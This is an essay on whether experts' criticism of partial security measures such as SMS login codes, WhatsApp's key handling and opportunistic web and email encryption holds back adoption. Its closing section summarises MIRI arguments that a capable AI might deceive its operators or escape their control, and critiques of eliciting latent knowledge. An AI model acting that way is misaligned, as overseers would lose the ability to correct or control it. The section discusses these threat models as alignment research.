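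Irwin argues that such critics hold back adoption because some of them decide what their companies offer. When someone proposes two-factor authentication, they object that it doesn't go far enough to be worth the money, and as a result many websites and apps don't offer it at all. This is more worrying than the critics' influence on individual readers, since one person's objection can remove the option for every customer. The argument is plausible, but Irwin names no company where this happened. Irwin also says the same people call the method too complex for users, so a company that did refuse might have done so for that reason.

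Few Google users had turned on two-factor authentication even before NIST's draft appeared, so the timing gives little support to the idea that the 2016 controversy caused the low numbers. In *Driving 2FA Adoption at Scale*, Golla, Ho and colleagues cite a 2015 study which found that no more than 6.4% of Google users had turned it on. In 2018 Google put the share at under 10%. Adoption might have grown faster without the criticism, but nobody has a comparison that would show whether it would have.

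Twitter's figures cover a later period, when the criticism was widely known. Between the second half of 2020 and the second half of 2021, the share of active accounts with any second factor rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. Among those accounts, the share using text codes fell from 80% to 74.4%. Together, these figures imply that the share of all active accounts using text codes rose from about 1.8% to 1.9%. If some people dropped text codes and were left with no second factor, others started using text codes at least as fast.

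Golla and colleagues also tested what makes people enrol, in experiments on American Facebook users who had no second factor. In the first, 697,212 people saw one of nine prompts at the top of their news feed, each combining one of three headlines with one of three explanations. About 1% of those who saw the plainest version clicked to turn on a second factor. A headline that put users in charge ("You can increase your protection against account hacking") raised the odds of a click by 33%. Explaining that Facebook would ask for a code at logins from unfamiliar devices raised them by 28%. A headline about the company's responsibility had no clear effect, and neither did a promise that setup would take just a few minutes.

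Three further experiments, each with about 600,000 people, changed the design of the prompt. Adding the user's first name raised the number of clicks by 26.3%, and covering the news feed until the user responded raised it by 22.1%. Putting a grey "Not Now" button beside the blue "Turn On" button raised clicks by 11.1%, perhaps because people who could put off the decision felt less pressured. After 90 days, 95.2% of the people who enrolled during the experiments still had the feature on.

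None of these prompts mentioned any weakness of text codes, so the experiments don't test dismissal. They do show that wording matters and that clearly explaining how the protection works can attract people. Even with the best headline, almost 99 people in a hundred did nothing. Few of them had probably read a NIST draft or an argument among security experts, so such criticism probably explains little of their inaction. People who had started seldom stopped, which fits the suspicion that criticism would mostly put off newcomers.

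### Twitter removes the codes

In mid-February 2023 Twitter announced that only subscribers to Twitter Blue, which cost $8 a month, could keep using text codes. Everyone else had until 20 March to move to an authenticator app or a security key, both of which remained free. Twitter would then switch off text codes for any non-paying account that still had them, leaving its owner with only a password.

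The latest figures on the *Account Security* page of X, formerly Twitter, cover the second half of 2021, when 2.6% of active accounts used two-factor authentication. Of those accounts, 74.4% used text codes, 28.9% an app and 0.5% a security key, according to McKay (2023). The shares add up to more than 100% because some people used several methods, but at least 70.6% had neither an app nor a key and relied on text codes alone. If the proportions had not changed much by 2023, Twitter was about to remove the only second factor from roughly seven in ten of the accounts that had one, except those whose owners paid.

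Twitter borrowed the critics' argument in its announcement, saying that "bad actors" had abused phone-based codes. But Musk, quoted by BuzzFeed News, complained that phone companies were cheating Twitter out of $60 million a year with fake requests for text codes. The experts McKay interviewed all believed that money was the main motive. One of them, Bertocci, said that managers often shrug at arguments about phishing, whereas "absolutely everyone is sensitive to the money argument". The exemption for subscribers also makes a pure security motive hard to believe. Experts' criticism of text codes probably made the decision easier to defend, but there is no sign that the criticism caused it.

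Many security professionals objected, including some who disliked text codes. Cluley called them his least favourite form of two-factor authentication but still worried about their removal. Andrew Shikiar, who runs the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes security keys and passkeys, complained that Twitter was taking away "the lowest threshold of 2FA" with no easy replacement. SecurityWeek (2023) reported a concern that subscribers might mistake the weakest method for a premium feature because they were paying for it.

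Other objections concerned people who could not easily switch. Twitter Blue was unavailable in some countries, and governments can block or outlaw authenticator apps, as a critic pointed out in WNYC's *Twitter will limit uses of SMS 2-factor authentication*. Some users tried to turn text codes off before the deadline but couldn't. In *Twitter Is Correct To Move Away From SMS Two Factor Authentication* (2023), Techdirt defended the decision to abandon text codes, though not the way Twitter went about it, and thought many people were overreacting.

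Bertocci predicted that many people would lose text codes and not bother to replace them. How many could do so before the change did net harm? After 20 March a non-paying user could no longer carry on as before, so everyone who had relied on text codes either switched or went without. If a share s of them switched, protection improved only when s × q > p, or

s > p/q

If security keys stopped every attack and Google's figures for text codes also held for Twitter, 96% of users would have had to switch to security keys for the change to reduce harm from bulk phishing, and 76% for it to reduce harm from targeted attacks. Most people who switched probably chose a free app instead, and Google's data don't show that app codes stop more bulk phishing than text codes do. But apps would have protected them from hijacked phone numbers, which was a gain for someone like Dorsey.

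X seems never to have published a count of how many users moved to another method and how many went without, and in November 2025 its security page still covered nothing after December 2021. Because the removal was forced and had a fixed date, such a count would have shown unusually clearly how many people upgrade when they lose a partial measure. It would not have measured the effect of criticism, since Twitter removed the codes from users whether or not they believed in them.

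### What critics can now recommend

When NIST published its 2016 draft, a critic of text codes could not recommend a replacement that was both clearly stronger and easy to adopt. Authenticator apps were free but didn't protect against fake login pages. Security keys cost money, and people had more trouble using them. Doerfler and colleagues found that Google users enrolled in two-factor authentication passed 82% of challenges by text code but only 67% of those that needed a security key, mostly because they skipped the challenge or gave up.

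Passkeys don't require users to buy anything, because their own phone or computer holds the secret. NIST recognizes the web standard behind passkeys as phishing-resistant, and CISA accepts them as an alternative to a physical key. However, CISA warns that some services still use text messages for account recovery, and users may have no way to turn this off.

A better replacement makes criticism of text codes less risky, but not by much for ordinary users. Text codes already stopped 96% of bulk phishing at Google. Even if passkeys stopped every attack, 24 people would have to switch to them to offset the added bulk phishing risk from each person who gave up text codes and used nothing instead. For targeted attacks, the number is only about 3.2. This supports CISA's decision to aim its bluntest advice at the people attackers are most likely to target.

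## The 2017 report of a WhatsApp "backdoor"

In April 2016 WhatsApp, which belongs to Facebook (now Meta), gave about a billion people end-to-end encryption in an app update. The encryption was automatic, unlike login codes, which people usually have to turn on. It scrambles a message on the sender's phone so that only the recipient's phone can unscramble it, which should prevent WhatsApp from reading it. In January 2017 the Guardian's *WhatsApp vulnerability allows snooping on encrypted messages* (2017) warned that Facebook could still read some messages. The original headline used the word "backdoor", which means a secret way in that somebody built on purpose.

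Dozens of security experts replied that the story would frighten people into using less secure apps. The newspaper eventually investigated whether it had.

### When the recipient gets a new phone

Each phone has a public key, which other people's phones use to encrypt messages to it, and a private key, which it uses to decrypt them. WhatsApp's server hands out the public keys. When people change phones or reinstall the app, they get a new pair, and the new private key can't decrypt messages encrypted with the old public key.

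EFF, a digital-rights group, illustrated the problem with two users, Alice and Bob. Alice sends Bob a message, but Bob has just dropped his phone in a lake, so the message waits on the server. Bob buys a new phone and reinstalls the app. What happens next depends on which app they use:

- Signal, a smaller app whose encryption method WhatsApp adopted, does not deliver the old message. It warns Alice that Bob has a new key and lets her decide whether to send the message again.
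- WhatsApp gives Alice's phone the new key, and the phone re-encrypts the message and sends it without asking her. She finds out afterwards, and only if she has switched on security notifications.

WhatsApp's design loses fewer messages, but even if Bob had never lost his phone, anyone in control of the server could announce a false key for him and read whatever Alice's phone re-encrypted with it. The attacker could be WhatsApp itself, a government that compelled it to help, or a hacker who broke in. The Guardian's amended story describes a simpler attack, in which a thief puts Bob's stolen SIM card in another phone and collects the messages still waiting for him.

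Security experts disagreed about how much an attacker could read. Signal's creator, Moxie Marlinspike, answered the Guardian the same day in *There is no WhatsApp 'backdoor'* (2017). He explained that WhatsApp will not re-encrypt a message once the sender sees the two ticks that confirm delivery. But Tobias Boelter, the Berkeley researcher whose findings the Guardian reported, had argued that a dishonest server could deliver messages, hold back the second tick, and then request the whole conversation again under a false key. Marlinspike's point doesn't rule this out, though the sender might notice replies to messages that still appeared undelivered.

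Marlinspike's stronger argument was that the server can't tell which users have switched on notifications, so anyone who tried the attack on many people would probably alert some of them. That makes it a poor method of mass surveillance. But the warning comes after the message has gone, which is too late to protect a dissident who could be jailed for a single message. EFF called the behaviour "certainly a vulnerability" but thought it irresponsible to call it a backdoor, and advised people at high risk to consider other apps.

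Signal, the app that critics recommended, was already giving up some protection for convenience. Until November 2016 its users had to approve every new key before they could continue a conversation, and many complained. In *Safety number updates* (2016), Marlinspike announced an optional mode that told users about a new key without blocking them. Engadget's *Signal tests changes to how users verify secure contacts* (2017) described a revised version that still held back messages in transit during a key change. According to Signal's *What is a safety number?*, users now have to approve a new key only for contacts they have marked as verified. Signal still does not resend undelivered messages.

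### The story and the open letter

Boelter had reported the weakness to Facebook in April 2016. Facebook replied that this was "expected behaviour" and that it was not working on a change. The Guardian's story of 13 January 2017 quoted a campaigner calling WhatsApp "an extremely insecure platform" and an academic calling the weakness "a gold mine for security agencies". It also said that Signal did not have the problem. The Guardian withdrew the word "backdoor" within eight hours but kept these quotations.

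A week later Zeynep Tufekci, a professor at the University of North Carolina, published an open letter asking for a retraction and an apology. About 40 security specialists signed it at first, according to Ceglowski's (2017) timeline, *Is The Guardian Backdoored?*, and 72 had signed by the time the newspaper reviewed the story. Tufekci compared the headline to "Vaccines kill people", a headline that is true in rare cases but would still do great harm.

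The Guardian had recommended Signal, but Tufekci expected few readers to switch to it. Undelivered messages had already put many people off Signal, including some with a lot at stake. Activists and journalists also needed to reach ordinary people, most of whom were not on Signal. In some countries people had reportedly gone to jail just for having an encryption app, so it was safer to use WhatsApp, which everybody had. Tufekci therefore thought frightened users would give up secure apps altogether. Showing everyone more warnings wouldn't help either, since people tire of them and click "yes" to whatever appears.

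Tufekci reported that worried activists, journalists and ordinary users had described others already switching from WhatsApp to plain text messages (SMS) and Facebook Messenger. This is the most direct claim in the affair that people abandoned WhatsApp, but the letter gives no numbers and identifies none of these people. Ceglowski repeats the claim about SMS without adding evidence, in a document written to shame the newspaper.

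The timeline is more useful for showing how the message changed as it spread. On 20 January, people taking part in the Women's March, a mass protest in the United States, received an email that cited the Guardian and said WhatsApp was "no longer considered by tech experts to be a safe app". Many experts had said nearly the opposite over the previous week. As with NIST's draft on text codes, a warning about one weakness had turned into a warning against the whole measure.

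In her letter, Tufekci also described the story she thought the Guardian should have written. The newspaper would have reported that a capable attacker might, with a lot of effort, read a few undelivered messages. It would also have told worried readers which setting to change, and suggested Signal to anyone who couldn't accept the remaining risk. That story would have explained the limits of WhatsApp's encryption without dismissing it, and dissidents would still have known what to do.

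### What the newspaper's review confirmed

Paul Chadwick, the Guardian's readers' editor, who handles complaints about its journalism, published a review on 28 June 2017. He found that the newspaper had not tested the claim with enough suitable experts and that mistakes at several stages had produced an overstated article. Mayhew (2017) reported in *Guardian Readers’ Editor says mistakes in WhatsApp security article...* that the review also confirmed that a Turkish government official had used the article in what amounted to an attempt to deter people from using WhatsApp, and that some activists who were moving to WhatsApp from a less secure service "became confused".

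Chadwick could not conclude that either effect was widespread, but added that "one case is one too many". The confused activists were still switching, which fits the earlier suspicion that criticism mostly affects newcomers. But Mayhew's report does not mention which service they ended up using, so their confusion does not show that they dropped out. The Turkish case shows that someone with an interest in driving people off an encrypted app can use a critic's words, but it does not show how many people listened.

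Chadwick refused to retract the whole story. The review found a clear public interest in reporting the weakness and in scrutinizing Facebook, since more than a billion people used WhatsApp. In the rewritten article, the Guardian criticizes WhatsApp for not making the automatic resending widely known and says that its help pages did not seem to mention it. The criticism is reasonable because Facebook said that nobody could intercept WhatsApp messages, and activists, dissidents and diplomats relied on the app. Any of them who took that promise literally had false assurance, and the low risk to most other users did not make them safer.

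EFF wanted WhatsApp to offer a stricter setting that worked like Signal's, so that people could increase their security without leaving the app. Marlinspike warned that if some users' phones waited for approval and others didn't, whoever controlled the server could tell which users were careful and which could be attacked unnoticed. The setting could therefore protect those who chose it while making it less risky to attack everyone else.

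For most people, Signal's extra protection against this rare attack was small, while moving to SMS gave up encryption entirely. By the break-even rule, the harm from a few people moving to SMS could outweigh the benefit from many moving to Signal. Moving to Signal was worth much more to a dissident who was likely to be a target. But nobody counted how many people made either move, so we can't use the rule to tell whether the story did net harm.

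WhatsApp grew from about a billion users when the story appeared to more than 3 billion by May 2026, according to Ars Technica's *Texas AG sues Meta over claims that WhatsApp doesn't provide end-to-end encryption* (2026). Growth on that scale could hide a million people leaving for a month. A proper test of the story's effect would compare monthly use of WhatsApp and SMS in Turkey, where the largest opposition newspaper carried the story, with use in a similar country where few people heard about it. No one seems to have published such a comparison. Researchers could also look for changes in use after the Texas lawsuit and after another that Bloomberg Law's *Lawsuit Claims Meta Can See WhatsApp Chats in Breach of Privacy* (2026) reported in January, although these lawsuits make a different accusation, that Meta has misled users about the encryption.

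### The belief that no app is safe

People can upgrade their login codes alone, but not their messaging app, because someone who moves to Signal can use it only with people who also have it. The same difficulty discourages people from leaving WhatsApp, so the story may have led few people to upgrade or drop out.

Interviews support this. For *Obstacles to the Adoption of Secure Communication Tools* (2017), Abu-Salma, Danilova and colleagues interviewed 60 people in the UK. Fifty said that the apps they used most were the ones most of their contacts used. Participants complained about awkward features, but these were not the main reason they stopped using an app. *Expert and Non-Expert Attitudes towards (Secure) Instant Messaging* (De Luca, Das and colleagues, 2016), based on a survey of 1,510 people and 31 interviews, also found that friends and contacts mattered more than security.

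Forty of the participants assumed that an app that worked well for calls and messages was also more secure. So when Signal protects people by not delivering a message, some users may take this as a sign of poor security. This supports Tufekci's view that it would be hard to win ordinary users over to a stricter app.

All but two participants believed that intelligence agencies, the companies that run the apps and skilled hackers could break into any messaging tool. Only three could explain how end-to-end encryption differs from ordinary encryption, which lets the company read messages. One participant thought it was pointless to protect data that the company had anyway. Abu-Salma and colleagues concluded that this sense of futility discourages people from adopting secure apps.

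The Guardian story probably did not create that belief. The paper lists web pages the researchers consulted in the summer of 2016, several months before the story. Years of similar reports may have contributed, and participants did mention newspaper articles among their influences, but the researchers did not test this. They recruited mainly through a London university, and 40 of the 60 participants were students. They also deliberately looked for people who did not think they were at risk of targeted surveillance, so the study provides little evidence about the activists Tufekci feared for.

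The reports of people moving to SMS are easier to believe because 53 of the 60 participants ranked it as the most secure way to send a written message, ahead of email and instant messages. Many reasoned that SMS must be secure because banks use it to send sensitive details. A frightened WhatsApp user who switched to SMS would have given up end-to-end encryption while believing SMS was safer.

Later studies found similar doubts. Fischer, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Encrypt It Really, Really Hardcore*, cite German interviews published in 2019 in which people thought no technical solution could stop a skilled attacker. They also interviewed 16 German WhatsApp users, half of them recruited from the researchers' friends and families. By then, all 16 had heard of end-to-end encryption, and most could explain what it was for. WhatsApp had for years displayed a notice about it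 at the top of every new chat. Many still doubted that it kept the company out, and one said that anyone could get in "if they want it enough".

Fischer and colleagues think these doubts are partly justified, because outsiders can't inspect WhatsApp's code and users have to trust the company to have written it honestly. Most of the participants did not trust the company, citing Meta's reputation and past scandals, but they used the app anyway, and several said they had little choice. Some avoided using it for sensitive information. One had emailed a scan of an identity card instead, and others read out passwords or card details over the phone. Email and phone calls are less secure for most purposes, so these people had given up WhatsApp's encryption only for the information they most wanted to protect. A few had chosen something better, such as Signal or a shared password manager.

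In 2023 Meta announced a new defence against false keys. WhatsApp keeps a list of users' public keys that it can add to but not remove from, and an outside company audits the list. Alice's phone can then check that it has received the same key for Bob as everybody else. The check can reveal a false key but can't prevent one. *Introducing Automatic Key Verification* (Yen, 2026) describes a similar feature that Signal introduced in August 2026. In both apps, Alice has to start the check on Bob's key herself.

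Fischer and colleagues asked their participants to try WhatsApp's version. A few felt somewhat safer, but others suspected that the animation did nothing, and some felt less secure than before. One had assumed that every chat was already encrypted and now thought that users had to switch the encryption on. The unfamiliar safeguard made this person doubt the old one, even though nobody had criticized WhatsApp during the task. Fischer and colleagues recommend that the app run the checks automatically and warn users only when it detects an attack.

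## Encrypting web pages and email without checking identity

In the WhatsApp attack, Alice's phone encrypts her message correctly but uses a false key, so the wrong person can read it. Web pages and email have the same weakness, because encrypting a connection doesn't establish who is at the other end. A passive attacker, who only listens, sees scrambled data. An active attacker can set up an encrypted connection with each side, posing as the website to the visitor and as the visitor to the website, and read everything that passes between them.

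To prevent this, a browser has to authenticate the website, which means checking that it is the site named in the address. The site presents a certificate, a file that ties its name to its encryption key. A certificate authority, an organization that browsers trust, signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the site. HTTPS, the secure version of the web's basic protocol, HTTP, depends on these certificates. Site owners can also sign their own certificates, which is free and provides equally strong encryption, but an attacker can easily do the same.

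For years, browsers showed an alarming warning for pages with self-signed certificates but none for unencrypted pages, which anyone on the network could read. Browser makers did this because someone who types an "https" address expects an authenticated site, and a self-signed certificate may mean that an attacker has intercepted the connection. But as a result, a site owner who wanted some encryption and didn't want to buy a certificate would alarm visitors less by not encrypting the site.

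### The argument for encrypting anyway

In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic intelligence agencies were collecting. Much of this surveillance was passive, so even unauthenticated encryption would have hindered it. The following year the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, published Dukhovni's case for such encryption, *Opportunistic Security* (2014).

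Dukhovni complained that security protocols had traditionally offered either full protection or no connection. No system could authenticate every computer on the internet, so most traffic went unencrypted, which made mass surveillance easy. Administrators often switched security off when users had trouble connecting, and people who saw too many certificate warnings learned to ignore them.

Dukhovni proposed treating no protection as the starting point and anything better as an improvement. Under this approach, two computers encrypt their connection if both can, and otherwise communicate without encryption. If they can also authenticate the encrypted connection, they do. "Opportunistic encryption" usually refers to encryption without authentication. Dukhovni also warned that administrators and users of network software faced with a stricter policy might "find it too restrictive and act to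 disable security entirely".

The proposal addresses some of the usual objections to partial measures. To avoid false assurance, software must not present unauthenticated encryption as equivalent to authenticated encryption. An administrator's demand for full protection takes precedence. Active attackers can still get through, but they have to pick their targets, because anyone who attacks everybody all the time will probably be noticed. Marlinspike made much the same argument about WhatsApp.

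### Chrome refuses

Engineers at the IETF were already designing HTTP/2, a faster version of the web's protocol, and some wanted it to include opportunistic encryption. *IETF 88 HTTP Security* (2013), a blog post about one of their meetings, calls the idea a possible "halfway point" to encrypting everything. Nottingham (2014), who drafted the proposal, explained that browsers would encrypt ordinary "http" pages without showing a lock icon or telling the user. Web servers could generate self-signed certificates automatically, so site owners would have almost nothing to do.

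William Chan, who worked on the code behind Google's Chrome, asked whether site owners would then decide that they didn't need HTTPS. Mike Belshe, another participant, didn't think anyone would, because people who didn't know they needed HTTPS probably wouldn't notice the new encryption either. Chan (2013) replied that some owners would see that encryption was on and stop there. More careful owners would notice that it lacked authentication and look into buying a certificate, but find this troublesome and settle for what they had. Others would try switching to HTTPS, discover how much work it took to replace all the unencrypted images and scripts on their pages, and settle too, telling themselves that the weaker option was almost as good.

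Chan was describing displacement, but admitted to having no data on it, and Belshe had none either. Another participant in the discussion saw HTTPS, the full measure Chan wanted to protect, as an inadequate partial measure too. This critic called its reliance on certificate authorities "very bad" and perhaps worse than no encryption, because it gave people a false sense of security.

In December 2013 Chan reported a consensus among the project's members not to build opportunistic encryption into the browser, even if the IETF standardized it, because they wanted to push websites towards HTTPS. This is an example of what Irwin suspected in the dispute over login codes, since Chrome's developers rejected the measure for every user at once and wrote down why.

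Mozilla released Firefox 37 with opportunistic encryption on 31 March 2015, and the browser accepted any certificate for this purpose, including self-signed ones, according to eWeek's *Firefox 37 Debuts With Opportunistic Encryption, Security Fixes* (2015). In CIO's *Security experts welcome Firefox encryption move*, Patrick McManus of Mozilla urged everyone who could use HTTPS to do so, but called the new feature "a strict improvement over the cleartext alternative" for old pages that couldn't yet move. Mozilla had to turn the feature off on 3 April because of a security flaw in the code behind it, eWeek's *Mozilla Dials Back on Firefox Opportunistic Encryption* (2015) reported.

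The IETF published the method as an experiment in *Opportunistic Security for HTTP/2* (Nottingham and Thomson, 2017). An earlier draft by Nottingham let a server present any certificate, but the final version required one that was valid for the site. Site owners still did not have to fix their pages, but they now needed the same certificate as for HTTPS, which removed much of the method's original appeal. In December 2021 the IETF reclassified the method as "Historic", having seen no evidence of widespread use.

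This is weak evidence that site owners didn't want opportunistic encryption, because Chrome never supported it, Firefox withdrew its first version within days, and the published version was harder to adopt than its supporters' first proposal.

### The full measure becomes almost free

Farrell (2013) pointed out to Chan that refusing the partial measure did nothing to make HTTPS easier. Between 30% and 40% of websites were set up for some form of encryption, and Farrell predicted that the figure would not reach 99% unless somebody helped the rest get certificates.

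Smith (2013), an engineer at Mozilla, agreed that this was where the effort should go. At least three companies already gave certificates away, but only to certain kinds of customer, and they couldn't automate deciding who qualified. Smith wanted browser makers to help create a free certificate that any site could get. A month earlier, Chan had made a similar suggestion, that web-server software offer to obtain and install a certificate during setup.

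Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, did roughly what they had asked for. Certificates had cost up to hundreds of dollars a year, according to the Internet Health Report, and owners had to request and renew them by hand. Let's Encrypt's certificates are free, and software on the web server can request and renew them. According to ISRG (2025), which runs Let's Encrypt, the service was announced in November 2014 and issued its first certificate in September 2015. It had issued a million by March 2016, and by late 2025 it often issued ten million in a day. Squarespace and Shopify, which host websites for other people, built Let's Encrypt into their services, so one company's decision could bring HTTPS to many sites.

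The share of encrypted page loads rose steeply over the same years. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that HTTPS accounted for 30–45% of page loads in Chrome in 2015 and 95–99% around 2020, after which growth mostly stopped. Threatpost reported that the worldwide share passed half in early 2017. ISRG's figures are lower, but they come from Firefox, and each browser counts only its own users. They rise from below 30% to about 80% in roughly five years and have stayed there since, though the United States has reached about 95%. Some of the pages still loaded without HTTPS are inside company and home networks, where certificates are still hard to get. When Thompson and colleagues left those out, HTTPS accounted for nearly 97% of Chrome's page loads on Linux, 98% on Windows and over 99% on Android and Mac.

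If the share of Firefox page loads using HTTPS rose steadily from 30% to 80% over five years, an average of 45% had no encryption during that time. Opportunistic encryption might have hidden many of them from passive listeners. Hardly anyone got to use it, so it is impossible to tell from the web alone whether it would also have slowed the move to HTTPS, as Chan feared.

Browsers have since reversed their treatment of unencrypted pages. In October 2026 Chrome began asking all users for permission before opening an unencrypted connection to a public website. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) explains that while much of the web still used HTTP, a "Not secure" label was the strongest warning a browser could give without making browsing unpleasant. The label also appeared only after the connection had exposed the user's data. In a trial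 that Thompson and colleagues describe, the median user saw fewer than one of the new warnings a week. A similar policy in 2015 would have interrupted people constantly, and they would presumably have learned to click through the warnings.

### Email accepts the weaker protection

An email usually travels from the sender's mail server to the recipient's. Since 2002, the receiving server has been able to announce that it supports encryption. The sending server then replies with the command STARTTLS, and the two encrypt the connection. If the announcement is missing or something goes wrong, the sending server normally delivers the message unencrypted. It rarely checks the receiving server's certificate, and neither the sender nor the recipient can see whether the connection was encrypted.

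*Neither Snow Nor Rain Nor MITM* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2015) measured how well this worked, using Gmail's connection records from January 2014 to April 2015. The encrypted share of outgoing mail rose from 52% to 80%, and of incoming mail from 33% to 60%. Most of the growth came from a few large providers. Over 20 days in May 2014, the outgoing share jumped from 47% to 71%, probably because Yahoo and Outlook had turned on STARTTLS.

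These gains were fast, but they came twelve years after STARTTLS appeared. An easy partial measure can evidently go unused for a long time even when few people object to it. One obstacle was that two of the five most popular mail-server programs sent everything unencrypted by default. Two of the five created a self-signed certificate during installation, which immediately protected incoming mail from passive listeners. On the web, the same kind of certificate would have frightened visitors away.

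Some mail servers may also have stopped encrypting by accident. In October 2014 the encrypted share of Gmail's outgoing mail fell from 73% to 50%, then soon recovered. The drop came around the time researchers disclosed POODLE, a flaw in an old version of web encryption. Durumeric and colleagues suspect that administrators tried to disable the old version and misconfigured their servers, so that some mail was sent unencrypted. The timing fits only roughly, because the share was lowest on the day of the disclosure, when few administrators would have had time to react.

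Critics of unauthenticated encryption were right that it is weak. Because mail servers fall back to unencrypted delivery, a device on the network can prevent encryption by garbling the STARTTLS command. Durumeric and colleagues found 41,405 mail servers whose connections showed signs of this tampering. The share of Gmail's incoming mail that came through such servers was small worldwide, but in one week of April 2015 it was 96% for mail from Tunisia and between 20% and 26% for mail from Iraq, Papua New Guinea, Nepal, Kenya, Uganda and Lesotho.

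Some security products, including ones made by Cisco, remove the command to inspect messages for attacks, so not all of this was spying. The networks that removed it from all their mail belonged to companies, banks, universities and hospitals as well as governments. Cisco's documentation did not mention the downside, so some administrators may not have known that they were sending mail across the public internet in readable form. A stricter protocol would have made the problem obvious, because the mail would not have arrived.

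Authentication had made much less progress than encryption. About 792,000 of the million most popular web domains had working mail servers, and 82% of these supported STARTTLS. Only 0.6% had a trusted certificate in the domain's own name. Another 34% had one in the mail server's name, which helps less, because an attacker who tampers with the internet's directory of names can redirect the message to another server. Durumeric and colleagues tested 19 large email and internet providers, and none of those that encrypted outgoing mail rejected a self-signed certificate. Server operators therefore had little reason to pay for a better one. Chan had feared something similar for the web, that site owners would stop at encryption because nothing pushed them to go further.

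A stronger standard, MTA-STS, arrived in 2018, sixteen years after STARTTLS. It lets a domain's owner announce, on an HTTPS website, that its mail servers support encryption and have valid certificates. A sending server that follows the standard refuses to deliver mail over a connection that fails either test. MTA-STS relies on the web's certificate system for authentication, so free web certificates make it cheaper to adopt as well. But it is voluntary for both sender and recipient, and senders that ignore it deliver mail as before. The 2015 measurements predate MTA-STS, so they can't show how much mail it protects today.

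### Why the web did better

Chrome's developers may have been right, since the web rejected the partial measure and got the full one, while email adopted the partial measure and stayed with it for years. But browser makers could put pressure on websites that nobody could put on mail servers. *TLS in HTTP/2* (2015) notes that the new protocol's specification made encryption optional, but that Firefox and Chrome made it compulsory in practice. A site that wanted the faster protocol had to adopt HTTPS. In early 2017 both browsers also began to warn users about unencrypted pages with password fields. Let's Encrypt gave browsers some of the credit in a 2020 statement reprinted in Changelog's *Let's Encrypt has issued 1 billion certificates*, because they had started to require HTTPS for more features.

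A mail provider that tried the same thing would mostly have hurt its own customers. If Gmail had refused to send unencrypted mail in April 2015, a fifth of its outgoing messages would not have arrived, and its users would have blamed Gmail. Durumeric and colleagues concluded that providers could not insist on encryption until nearly every server supported it. Browsers had the same problem with unencrypted pages, but they could increase pressure on websites gradually by warning people and still letting them through.

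Google also encouraged encryption through its search engine. In August 2014 it announced that it would rank HTTPS sites slightly higher, which gave businesses a commercial reason to switch a year before Let's Encrypt issued its first certificate. Snowden's revelations may have encouraged encryption of both web pages and email. Because so many causes overlapped in the same few years, it is impossible to tell from the rise in encrypted page loads how much each contributed. In *A Note from our Executive Director* (Aas, 2025), the head of ISRG accepts that Let's Encrypt "can't claim all the credit".

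Cheap certificates and pressure from browsers probably mattered to different sites. Smith observed in 2013 that Wikipedia, Reddit and Bing were not fully on HTTPS, and the price of a certificate plainly wasn't the obstacle for them. Smith blamed slower performance, the work of moving old pages and a lack of motivation, and pressure from browsers could at least provide motivation. Without free certificates, someone running a small site as a hobby would have needed money and an afternoon's work to get rid of a warning in the address bar.

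The web could adopt both measures, and Belshe wanted it to. Mozilla released opportunistic encryption in Firefox while also sponsoring Let's Encrypt, so working on the partial measure did not stop at least one organization from supporting the full one.

Chan and Smith, who opposed opportunistic encryption, identified what made the full measure hard to adopt and proposed ways to make it easier, which critics of text-message codes and WhatsApp mostly did not do. Other people then built something very similar to what they proposed, and that probably did far more for web security than the refusal itself. But when Chrome's developers refused in December 2013, nobody had announced Let's Encrypt, and it might have failed. Farrell had asked engineers to keep working on opportunistic encryption as a backup in case HTTPS didn't spread, which was a reasonable precaution given what anyone knew at the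 time.

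## Alignment methods said to miss the hard part

Chan and Smith could oppose a weak form of web encryption because a stronger one, HTTPS, already existed. People who dismiss today's alignment methods have no such alternative to recommend. They think these methods make current AI systems behave better but would not stop a far more capable one from killing everybody, and they admit that nobody yet knows what would. A researcher who accepts this criticism and wants a stronger method has to start on a problem they may well fail to solve.

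### The argument about having only one try

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a long list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's, would kill everyone. He would accept an AGI that carried out some huge, useful task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He claims that current methods fall short of even this very low standard, so he isn't making the mistake that Demsetz described, of rejecting something real because it falls short of an ideal.

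His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers can't train an AI by letting it do catastrophic things and correcting it afterwards. They have to train and test it while it is too weak to do much damage.
2. A more capable system will have options that the weaker one lacked, such as deceiving its operators or escaping their control. Good behaviour learned earlier may not carry over, and if capability rises quickly, many safeguards may fail at about the same time.
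3. If the first serious failure kills everyone, nobody can learn from it.
4. Most alignment researchers pick problems on which they can publish a success. More money would mostly pay for more of the same, and bury what little real progress there is.

Yudkowsky attributes most of the danger to the lack of a second try. He thinks ordinary science would solve alignment given a century and unlimited retries, and that the solutions might even be simple. He also doesn't think it would help much if one careful company built only weak, safe systems. He compares them to a sponge, which is perfectly safe but doesn't stop anybody else's AI, and he expects that a less careful company would soon build something stronger.

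Yudkowsky's main evidence that good behaviour might not carry over is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had many children, and for most of history human desires served that end well enough. Then people became clever enough to invent contraception, which let them satisfy those desires without having children. He concludes that abilities carry over to new situations better than goals do. This is a single example, and one reader objected that evolution shaped how people learn, while each person's goals come from that learning. On this view, a child's upbringing would be a closer comparison with training an AI.

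### Soares's verdicts on two research plans

The same year, Nate Soares, also of MIRI, reviewed about a dozen research plans to see whether each dealt with what he calls the "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly start to work far outside its training, while its good behaviour does not. Most of the reviews are imaginary conversations with the researchers, and Soares warns that he has probably misunderstood some of them.

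One plan, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), would train a second system to report what an AI knows, including whether it is thinking about deceiving its developers, so that they could correct it early. Soares objects that after a sharp left turn the AI may be gaining abilities by some route other than training, much as people built up technology through culture and not through their genes. Further training might then come too late. The AI might also think in concepts that the second system can't interpret. If the second system becomes capable enough to keep up, the developers must keep it honest too, which is the problem they started with. Soares concludes that the plan assumes the hard part is already solved.

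A researcher who worked on ELK replied that nobody had intended it to deal with a sharp left turn, and that it was one part of a plan in which other work would have to supply the rest. If so, Soares had judged ELK as if it were the whole plan.

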